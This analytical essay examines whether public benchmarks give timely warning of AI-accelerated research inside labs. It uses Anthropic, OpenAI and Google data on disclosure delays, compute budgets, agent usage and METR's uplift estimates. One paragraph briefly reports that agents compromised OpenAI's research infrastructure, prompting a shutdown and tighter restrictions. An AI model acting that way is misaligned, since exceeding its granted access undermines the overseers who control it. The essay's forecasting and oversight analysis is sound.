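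This calculation is too favourable to the laboratory. It assumes that the successful attempt is easy to recognise, which is true when a program measures training speed but not when the output is an argument about which direction to pursue. It also assumes that failures are independent. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near the limit of its abilities, the model failed every attempt at about a third of them, and a hundred more attempts at those tasks might have failed too.

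Anthropic runs agents on this scale. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That is 720,000 agent-hours a day, equal to 5,000 runs of the shadow evaluations, in which an agent had six days, or 144 agent-hours, for each question. Most of Anthropic's agents were presumably doing ordinary engineering, and thousands of small jobs are not equivalent to one good research project. But outsiders have never tested what a frontier model can do with anywhere near that many copies.

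Peter Wildeford, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, gave a rough estimate of 10,000-fold for the difference in computing between AI companies' use of their models and the public's. Even without an unreleased model, a laboratory may be able to exceed its public scores by running the same model with a larger computing budget.

### PostTrainBench, Locus and the cost of a larger test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents post-train language models, a job that every AI laboratory does. An agent gets a small model that has only been pre-trained, and has ten hours on one H100 chip to improve its score on a chosen test. The best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the human baseline, which is the official versions that the models' own developers post-trained.

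The comparison is uneven. The developers had whole teams and far more computing power than the agent's ten chip-hours, but they were trying to make a generally useful model, while the agent had to improve only one score at a time. An agent that scores below the baseline might therefore be a worse researcher than the developers, or it might have run out of time.

Locus, a research system from the start-up Intology, passed the human baseline with a very large computing budget. The date on which AI passes the benchmark therefore depends on the budget, and agents at the standard budget could still be failing when a system with a larger one passes. Locus also has a different scaffold from an ordinary agent, so its result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the budget. This hardly matters for forecasting what a laboratory can do, because the laboratory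 has both advantages.

Public tests have small computing budgets because they require many attempts. RSI Bench allows up to 12 H100-hours per attempt, and with 13 models each making three attempts at 45 tasks, a full set of results takes 1,755 attempts and up to about 21,000 H100-hours. At the 3,000 H100-hours per attempt that InnovationEval allowed, the same set would take more than five million. Testers who want larger projects must therefore accept fewer tasks or fewer models, and results from a handful of projects depend more on chance.

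In the formula, this affects *G*, because a model has to pass the benchmark under the benchmark's rules but can do research with the laboratory's own tools and budget. Suppose those resources are worth six months of model progress. A gap of eight months measured with equal resources then shrinks to two, and a gap of three months becomes minus three. In the second case, the laboratory can do the research before any model passes the public test, even if it publishes every score immediately.

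A tester could check how much a larger computing budget matters by running the same model at several budgets. If the score levels off early, a laboratory's extra spending probably adds little. If the score is still rising at the largest budget anyone has tried, the standard score is a poor guide to what the developer can do. ResearchGym's agents stopped improving after about nine hours, which suggests that scores level off early, but they used 2025 models and a single chip. PostTrainBench and Locus suggest that post-training scores may not level off so early.

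### Rivals, disclosure and poor research choices

Competition is the usual reason to expect *D* to stay short. A company earns little from a model it doesn't sell, and a rival that releases first may take its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public in the autumn of 2026, so they had an extra reason to show investors strong products. Axios argued in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that competitive pressure can push companies into decisions they would otherwise avoid.

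However, competition shortens *D* only as long as sales matter more than the research advantage. Once a model noticeably speeds up work on its successor, the company can stay ahead by using it internally without disclosing it. In a mild example, Anthropic benefited from Model 2 in coding and data generation without offering it to customers, while OpenAI was holding back Astra. When the research advantage matters more than sales, competition might increase secrecy, particularly if competitors could learn from a published score that a new method works.

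In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted METR's assessment because revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions, so outsiders learned something important about models they could not test. But they had to trust METR's judgement, and the assessment depended on an invitation from Anthropic.

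Voluntary disclosure therefore shows that unreleased models aren't necessarily invisible, but it is a poor basis for predicting how soon outsiders will hear about the next one. Prompt disclosure is also less useful if it understates the evidence. The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report came out within a month or so of the end of Model 2's training, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought it understated how fast research was accelerating.

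Outsiders can reduce the advantage of private scaffolds more easily. Locus came from a start-up, and the agents in the shadow evaluations used widely available software. Good ideas for scaffolds tend to spread because engineers can copy a procedure they have seen work. A laboratory's code, records of failed experiments and chips are much harder to copy, so public tests will probably close some of these gaps but not others.

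Evidence from whole projects is a more serious challenge to the argument for a lag. Agents in the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval made poor use of the budgets they already had, and a larger budget would have let them repeat the same mistakes with more computing power. Running many attempts in parallel helps when a program can pick out the best result, but it doesn't help if every agent abandons a promising method after a few bad experiments.

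Conditions inside Anthropic support this. The company had unreleased models, its own code and tools, and tens of thousands of agents, but its August figures showed that Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any area of R&D the company had measured. McCandlish described METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's private resources were evidently not enough to turn the models of mid-2026 into fully automated researchers, though they may well have helped AI double the pace of the company's human researchers sooner.

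### When the disclosure delay would exceed the other two

A benchmark lags only if *D* is longer than *G + A*. If *D* is 42 days, as with Mythos Preview, the capability gap and the integration delay must total less than six weeks. If *D* is 83 days or more, as with Model 2 when counting from its use to a release, they could total nearly three months.

Anthropic's tests were nearly saturated in November 2025, and full automation had still not arrived by December 2026, more than a year later. That gap is already much longer than any delay in the table. Those tests cannot lag full automation, because their scores are already public. Only a much harder benchmark could, one that models first pass when they are already within weeks or months of doing the whole job.

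A faster pace makes this easier. Suppose a model passes such a benchmark when 12 months of progress remain at the pace of that moment, and that the laboratory needs no time to put the capable system to work. If research speeds up as soon as staff start using the model, it would have to go this much faster for the onset to arrive before the score:

| Disclosure delay | Speed-up above which the benchmark lags |
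|---|---|
| 42 days | 8.7 times |
| 83 days | 4.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 12 months | None needed |

An eightfold speed-up within six weeks of a model's first use would be extraordinary. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up for Anthropic's whole year, so a company that withheld its scores for more than six months could plausibly produce a lag without a sudden explosion in progress. Every close rival would also have to be slower or equally secretive. If a test had only three months of progress remaining and the pace doubled, a delay of just over six weeks would be enough.

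The conditions are much weaker for assisted acceleration. *G* can already be negative when a benchmark requires agents to work alone, and private tools lower it further. If a laboratory's researchers reach a doubled pace four months before any model passes, and *A* is one month, the benchmark lags by three months even without secrecy. A 42-day disclosure delay increases the lag to about four and a half months.

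All of this depends on how quickly a laboratory can put a capable system to work. If *G* is not negative and reorganising the research takes at least six weeks, a delay like that of Mythos Preview cannot make benchmarks lag.

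## Why capable agents do not speed up a laboratory at once

The integration delay, *A*, exists because researchers have to learn what they can hand over to a better model, somebody has to check the results, and researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

Most of the published detail comes from OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In the months they cover, OpenAI's use of agents grew enormously, but people still made most of the important decisions.

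### Learning to delegate

At the start of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August that use was worth more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. It reached $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 in August to $11,000 in September and $23,000 in October.

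These people work for the same company and presumably have access to much the same models, so the spread in their usage suggests that habits change slowly. In October the median researcher used only about a third as much as the heaviest tenth had used two months earlier. But some of the difference must come from their jobs, because OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers, and many of them may never have a reason to run $23,000 worth of agents in a day.

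OpenAI also counts agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent running. Until June, its agents ran for less time in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The October figure was 5.7 per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That figure is per calendar day, so it comes to about 8 per working day for someone who works five days a week. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) dates the start of the rise to May.

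*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures running time, not the work of three extra researchers. An agent that never stops adds three agent-workdays every day, so a researcher would reach 5.7 by keeping two agents running almost round the clock. An agent that spends all night repeating a bad experiment counts as much as one that solves the problem. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports a 124-fold rise since December in the typical research employee's output, which makes sense only as a measure of what the agents produced.

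Researchers have also changed what they delegate. In January they mainly used agents to write research and infrastructure code. By August they also relied on them for technical help and for monitoring training runs, and gave them longer tasks. High-level planning still accounted for a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Broken experiments did become less of an obstacle. Several teams had held office hours to help colleagues fix them, and attendance fell so much that one team ended its sessions.

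### Checking the results

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters, because over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

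The November report gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It varied even more by the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
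| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to cut its serving costs by 20%, even though a success rate of 25% makes agents look almost useless for this work. An engineer can get good work out of an agent that usually fails alone by discarding the bad attempts and correcting the promising ones.

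Whether this saves time depends mostly on the checking. Suppose a task would take a researcher *T* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *q*, and writing the instructions and checking the result take *c* hours. If the agent fails, the researcher starts again from nothing:

**Expected time with the agent = *c* + (1 − *q*) × *T***

Delegating a task saves time only when *c*, the time spent on instructions and checking, is less than *q* × *T*, the agents' success rate multiplied by the length of the task. In March, the agents' success rate was 13%, so delegating a six-hour task was worthwhile only if instructions and checking took less than 47 minutes. In October, the rate was 35% and the limit was just over two hours. Many more tasks became worth delegating, although the agents still failed at most of them.

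The calculation assumes that researchers can recognise a failure. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction. According to Infobae, some of OpenAI's researchers described the agents' output as "AI slop" that they had to review closely before running anything at scale. An undetected mistake can spoil a large experiment and waste far more time than the six hours the agent might have saved. Researchers therefore have good reason to watch an agent for some time before they trust it with expensive work.

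Part of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks, as OpenAI warned. Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the total to three fifths, the average success rate rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Technical help and monitoring, where agents do best, were in fact among the uses that grew most between January and August. But researchers were also handing over harder work, which would lower the average. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

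### Chips and security restrictions

An experiment that an agent codes in an hour may still wait days for chips. In August, OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power by then. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Agents also need chips to run. The head of Google DeepMind's work on self-improvement has written about a post-training team that asked for a quota of the Gemini 4 Argon model instead of raw chips, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

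OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, a team willing to lose 40% of its people would be getting about 1.7 times as much done with agents as without them (1 / 0.6). The same reasoning gives 1.4 for computing power. These gains are large but far smaller than the elevenfold rise in running time. They are probably also overestimates, because a team that loses 40% of its people usually keeps more than 60% of its output.

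Security measures can also delay the use of a capable model. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rearranged their work. On 7 August, the company confined Astra to more secure environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in these workloads fell by a further 59.2%.

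But OpenAI's researchers quickly found other uses for the chips. Work on other models made up for about 85% of the fall, so total computing hardly changed. Restrictions on one model can therefore lengthen *A* for that model without slowing the laboratory's other research much.

### Who had the ideas, and how fast the models improved

The pre-training researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas behind both models.

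These accounts are recollections, and researchers have an obvious reason to remember their own contribution. But the accounts are consistent with how little planning the staff delegate. One interviewee had no confidence that people would stay better at generating ideas for long.

The models' measured progress changed much less than the use of agents did. OpenAI's frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's own measure of the whole field has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the two versions use different tests. The OpenAI average also includes many months before agents did much work, so it could easily hide a large acceleration that began in the summer.

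Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety and security report, similarly concludes that AI R&D has not significantly accelerated end to end, although AI is automating some components. The assessment rests on a survey of 12 senior staff, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*. AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but in September agents handled only 11.9% of proposed code changes entirely, up from 7.5% in April.

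Google also tracks Gemini's improvement on 92 tests. Its index has risen by 0.118 points a month since April, 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference is not statistically significant. Google attributes Argon's unusually high score to investment and computing power. In the same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement because Gemini models were helping to build their successors. His statement is compatible with the report, since AI can help at many points without making the whole process noticeably faster.

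### Do benchmark time horizons overstate real work?

OpenAI's success rates look poor beside METR's time horizons, some of which are now about a week. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues from this contrast that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them badly overstate what AI can do. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

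Anyone can check this roughly by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two published success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam's 80% figure looks about right, though here it is extrapolated from much longer tasks. But the trend depends heavily on the choice of 80%. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the recent 3.6 months on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly moved.

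Failures unrelated to task length may explain part of this. Even a very good agent will fail if a researcher leaves out essential information or a tool is broken. If this happens in a fifth of cases, no agent can succeed more than 80% of the time at any task length. Naam raises OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible ones and broken tools, but the resulting horizon depends heavily on the size of the allowance. Google has published figures for only one period, which is not enough to tell whether its gap is growing.

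The tasks are not very comparable either. METR's are self-contained and have clear instructions, while OpenAI's are whatever its staff chose to give to agents. Those might include a task that seemed unlikely to succeed, which a researcher tried because little would be lost if it failed. As agents improve, people may try them on harder tasks, and the success rate would then understate the improvement.

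METR and OpenAI also judge success differently. METR mostly scores its tasks automatically. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge the outcomes of real work and left out the cases where it was uncertain. Many useful results don't count as unattended success because a person stepped in. For example, an agent that needs one sentence of correction during a six-hour task still saves its user most of a day.

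The estimates of human time probably matter most. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's staff know their own code. Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table. If specialists were ten times as fast, a gap of less than twofold would remain. But ten is the top of the range, and OpenAI's times are estimates that nobody has checked by timing the work.

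Naam is right that a week-long horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a week of a laboratory's work unattended, but the figures are much weaker evidence that progress has slowed. If the 18-fold gap stayed constant, agents would reach a given horizon on real work about four doublings later than on METR's tasks, or 15 months later at the recent pace. METR's results would then give more warning of full automation than they appear to.

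Agents that usually fail when working alone can still speed up research if people do the parts the agents get wrong. How much the laboratory gains then depends on how much of the work is left for people.

### Why the remaining work dominates

According to Amdahl's law, if AI does a share *p* of a laboratory's work *s* times as fast, all the work together goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*) times as fast.

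Suppose a project takes ten weeks and agents can do six weeks of it 12 times as fast, which is the uplift Anthropic's staff reported for themselves in 2026. Those six weeks shrink to half a week. The other four don't change, so the project takes four and a half weeks, about 2.2 times as fast as before.

The four weeks of unchanged work now make up 89% of the project. Doubling the agents' speed again, to 24 times, would save only another quarter of a week. If agents instead took over two of the remaining four weeks at the old twelvefold speed, the project would go 3.75 times as fast. The share of the work that AI can speed up therefore soon matters much more than how fast it does that share:

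| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 7.7 | 20 |

With agents 12 times as fast, a tenfold overall gain would require them to take over about 98% of the work.

Estimating the speedup requires knowing how much of the time the work took before AI has been automated, which companies rarely publish. The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute. If writing code used to take a fifth of Google DeepMind's research time (an invented figure) and AI now writes three quarters of that code instantly, research as a whole would go only about 18% faster. That would fit Google's finding of no significant acceleration.

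The formula can overstate the speed-up because it leaves out new work, such as checking the agents' output. If checking takes a week, the ten-week project now takes five and a half weeks, and the speed-up falls to 1.8 times. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a researcher writes the next experiment's code while the current one runs for three weeks, finishing the code in a day doesn't produce the next result any sooner.

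The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that agents leave part of the work unchanged when they can shrink it. Agents that make training code more efficient let the same chips run more experiments, which shortens the wait. Cheap labour might also let a team test an idea thoroughly on a small model before using a month of computing on it.

Faster research also doesn't speed up overall AI progress by the same amount. If algorithms and computing power contribute equally to progress, as in the AI 2027 forecast, research that goes 2.2 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.6 times as fast, unless the supply of chips also grows faster.

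### Uplift is hard to judge from the inside

Even an accurate measure of uplift can overstate how much AI speeds up the laboratory. Someone who builds 12 data dashboards in the time one used to take has a twelvefold uplift on that task, but the laboratory may have needed only two. People also tend to use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and an hour saved on such a job does not take an hour off the development of the next model.

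People's reports of how much AI speeds up their work can also be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI.

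The result is weak evidence of what agents could do by late 2026. METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with newer tools and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial appeared to take 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though the estimates were uncertain enough that there might have been no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the study or held back the tasks AI would help with most.

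Uplift is hard to measure in a laboratory whose staff use agents all day, because nearly everyone would object to joining the group without AI, and those who agreed would be unusual. Infobae reports that in OpenAI's own survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. That is good evidence that they value the agents, but it does not show that the agents speed them up, since the developers in METR's first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down.

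The developers overestimated their speed with AI by about half. If Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake, their real uplift would be about eightfold instead of 12-fold. This would lower the overall speed-up in the ten-week project only from 2.2 to 2.1. Misjudging the share of work that AI speeds up would have a much larger effect. If that share were 40% instead of 60%, the overall speed-up would be 1.6.

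### How long the integration delay lasts

OpenAI's median use of agents quadrupled between mid-August and October, so the company was still changing how it worked after more than six weeks. But better models also arrived during that period, and they would have increased use even if everyone already knew how to delegate. The rise is therefore only rough evidence that *A* was a matter of months.

The delay should be much shorter for a model that does the same jobs better. Researchers already have the tools, the permissions and the habit of checking, so they can switch to the new model within days unless security rules prevent it. If such a model brings a laboratory to assisted acceleration, *A* could be close to zero, and a six-week disclosure delay would be enough to make a benchmark lag.

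Full automation would require agents to take over planning, which OpenAI's staff have hardly begun to delegate. Staff would have to learn how far to trust an agent's choice of experiments, and a bad choice may not become apparent for months. But agents that could plan well could also help to reorganise the laboratory and check one another's results, so the months that OpenAI needed in 2026 could be a poor guide to how long this last step would take.

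## What public scores showed while research at Anthropic and OpenAI sped up

Before 2026, outsiders had many benchmark scores but very few measurements from inside a laboratory to compare them with. Then, in November 2026, METR reported on 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI published figures on how well its base models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text. Neither company had fully automated its research, so these cases can only test whether benchmarks gave warning of assisted acceleration, in which a laboratory's pace doubles with people still in charge.

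### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. METR held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, headcount, computing records and internal documents about research that agents had done on their own. Anthropic turned down a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

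METR concluded, in passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

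METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that the company's computing power for training models had not started to grow faster. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI was mostly helping people, not working alone, though Scripps News reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that this might change soon.

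The 80% figure is much less certain than the doubling. Anthropic could also have sped up because it hired more researchers, found a better training method or spent more on experiments. METR's full report estimated the contributions of compute, data and algorithms, but Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to check the 80%.

Progress also sped up in 2024, when AI agents did very little research. According to Epoch AI, the best public ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast that April, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If one new approach to training nearly doubled the whole field's pace, another could explain more of Anthropic's speed-up than METR thinks.

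Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

### How an index of benchmarks shows an acceleration

ECI combines many benchmarks through item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability, *m*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. A third number, *k*, sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability:

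**Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*m* − *b*)))**

If *k* is 0.2, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and one 20 points above it should score 98%. The benchmark is nearly saturated, so it barely separates the two models. A harder benchmark can separate them, and the scores of models tested on both benchmarks connect the results. The index can therefore keep rising after individual benchmarks reach their ceilings, as long as people keep adding harder ones.

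AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a technical description of the index. AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable because few scores link the internal tests to Epoch AI's public data. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later line's slope by the earlier one's. If the earlier line rises 10 points a year and the later one rises 19, the ratio is 1.9.

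This method takes time to detect a change. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a public score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. Suppose progress doubles from 14 points a year to 28. After three months, the best model is only 3.5 points above the old trend, a difference that could come from the uncertainty in a single score. After six months, the difference is 7 points, about as wide as the whole interval for Gemini 3 Pro. Outsiders could therefore miss a real doubling for several months even if laboratories published every score on the first day, just as they could if disclosure took longer.

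METR's main published evidence for the doubling was thus a set of benchmark scores, the kind of evidence outsiders already use. Outsiders lacked access to the unreleased models and, to some extent, to Anthropic's internal tests. Benchmarks detected the faster research well enough once METR could see scores for the unreleased models, which counts against the view that they cannot do so in principle.

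### Why the true acceleration could be smaller

The figure of 1.9 is sensitive to how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. In that case, their scores are a misleading guide to Anthropic's earlier progress, and 1.9 is closer to the true figure. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that 1.9 doesn't measure the whole field.

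METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks, so a laboratory could double its pace on AECI while its models' research judgement improved no faster than before. Acceleration has varied between public tests. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four public metrics and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such tight limits.

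Ramez Naam's argument that benchmarks exaggerate real progress is only indirect evidence against METR's estimate. Naam used task success rates from inside OpenAI and Google but little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic had not published anything as detailed. Anthropic's pace could have doubled even if Naam is right about OpenAI and Google.

### Staff reports of twelvefold uplift

Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5.

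Similar figures had been public for almost a year. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, gave a median self-reported uplift of 2 among heavy users, according to a forum post by wunan. The April 2026 survey gave 4, and the later figure for Mythos 5 works out to about 6. Together, the reports suggest that uplift doubled roughly every four months between November 2025 and October 2026. But Anthropic asked different questions of different groups of employees, which may explain some of this growth.

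METR found the reports consistent with a doubled pace but hard to interpret. In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR had judged that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge this kind of thing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for more basic information, including the wording of the question and how long people had spent answering it.

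These are good reasons to distrust the number 12. The direction of the change is more believable, because staff who always exaggerated by the same factor would still report a rise when the models improved. Even so, a rise in individual uplift from 2 to 12 doesn't mean the laboratory became six times as fast.

### What Anthropic disclosed before November

The first outside estimates were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, published before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time it was written. Engineering is only part of research, so this implied a smaller speed-up for the whole laboratory.

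In June, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company said the figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measured the quantity of code and not its quality.

A July note by METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold rise meant for research. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line of code was as useful as before and tried several standard economic models. All of them put the uplift of an Anthropic researcher from coding agents alone above 2. A simple model shows why the assumptions matter:

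**Uplift = (increase in code)^(coding's share of the work)**

If coding is a third of the work, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of exactly 2. If it is a fifth, the uplift is 1.5. If each line of the extra code is worth half as much, the useful increase is fourfold, and the uplift with a one-third share is 1.6. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accepted the assumptions or the conclusion. Still, the note was a public argument for a large speed-up four months before METR's assessment, and Kwa needed no secret information to write it.

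Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the same day that the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI R&D had saturated by then, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so they could no longer help settle the question.

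Anthropic was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR has a good point, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Readers of the public version could easily have concluded that a doubling was still some way off.

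Anthropic published two more estimates in the autumn. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic also wrote that its measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and that the model remained far from replacing its researchers. The card included an outside evaluation by METR. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a low-budget contest to train a small language model quickly, to judge whether AI was already dramatically accelerating Anthropic's R&D. The estimate rose to 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic announced on 7 October (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Its Fastest Model, At 75% Lower Cost*, 2026).

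The words "AI-attributable" make Anthropic's statement easier to reconcile with METR's. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it accounted for a speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times. The pace of progress could therefore have roughly doubled while the speed-up due to AI was still less than twofold. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces.

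### One step or a faster trend?

Scores from released models gave some support to the claim that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then continued at the old rate. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 after Mythos Preview, it compared both models with a straight line through the scores of its earlier frontier models, which had risen by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7 was one point above it, within the margin of error.

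Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that progress returned to the old pace, though, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not advance the frontier. A company can release a smaller, cheaper model that falls on the old trend line while its best models improve much faster.

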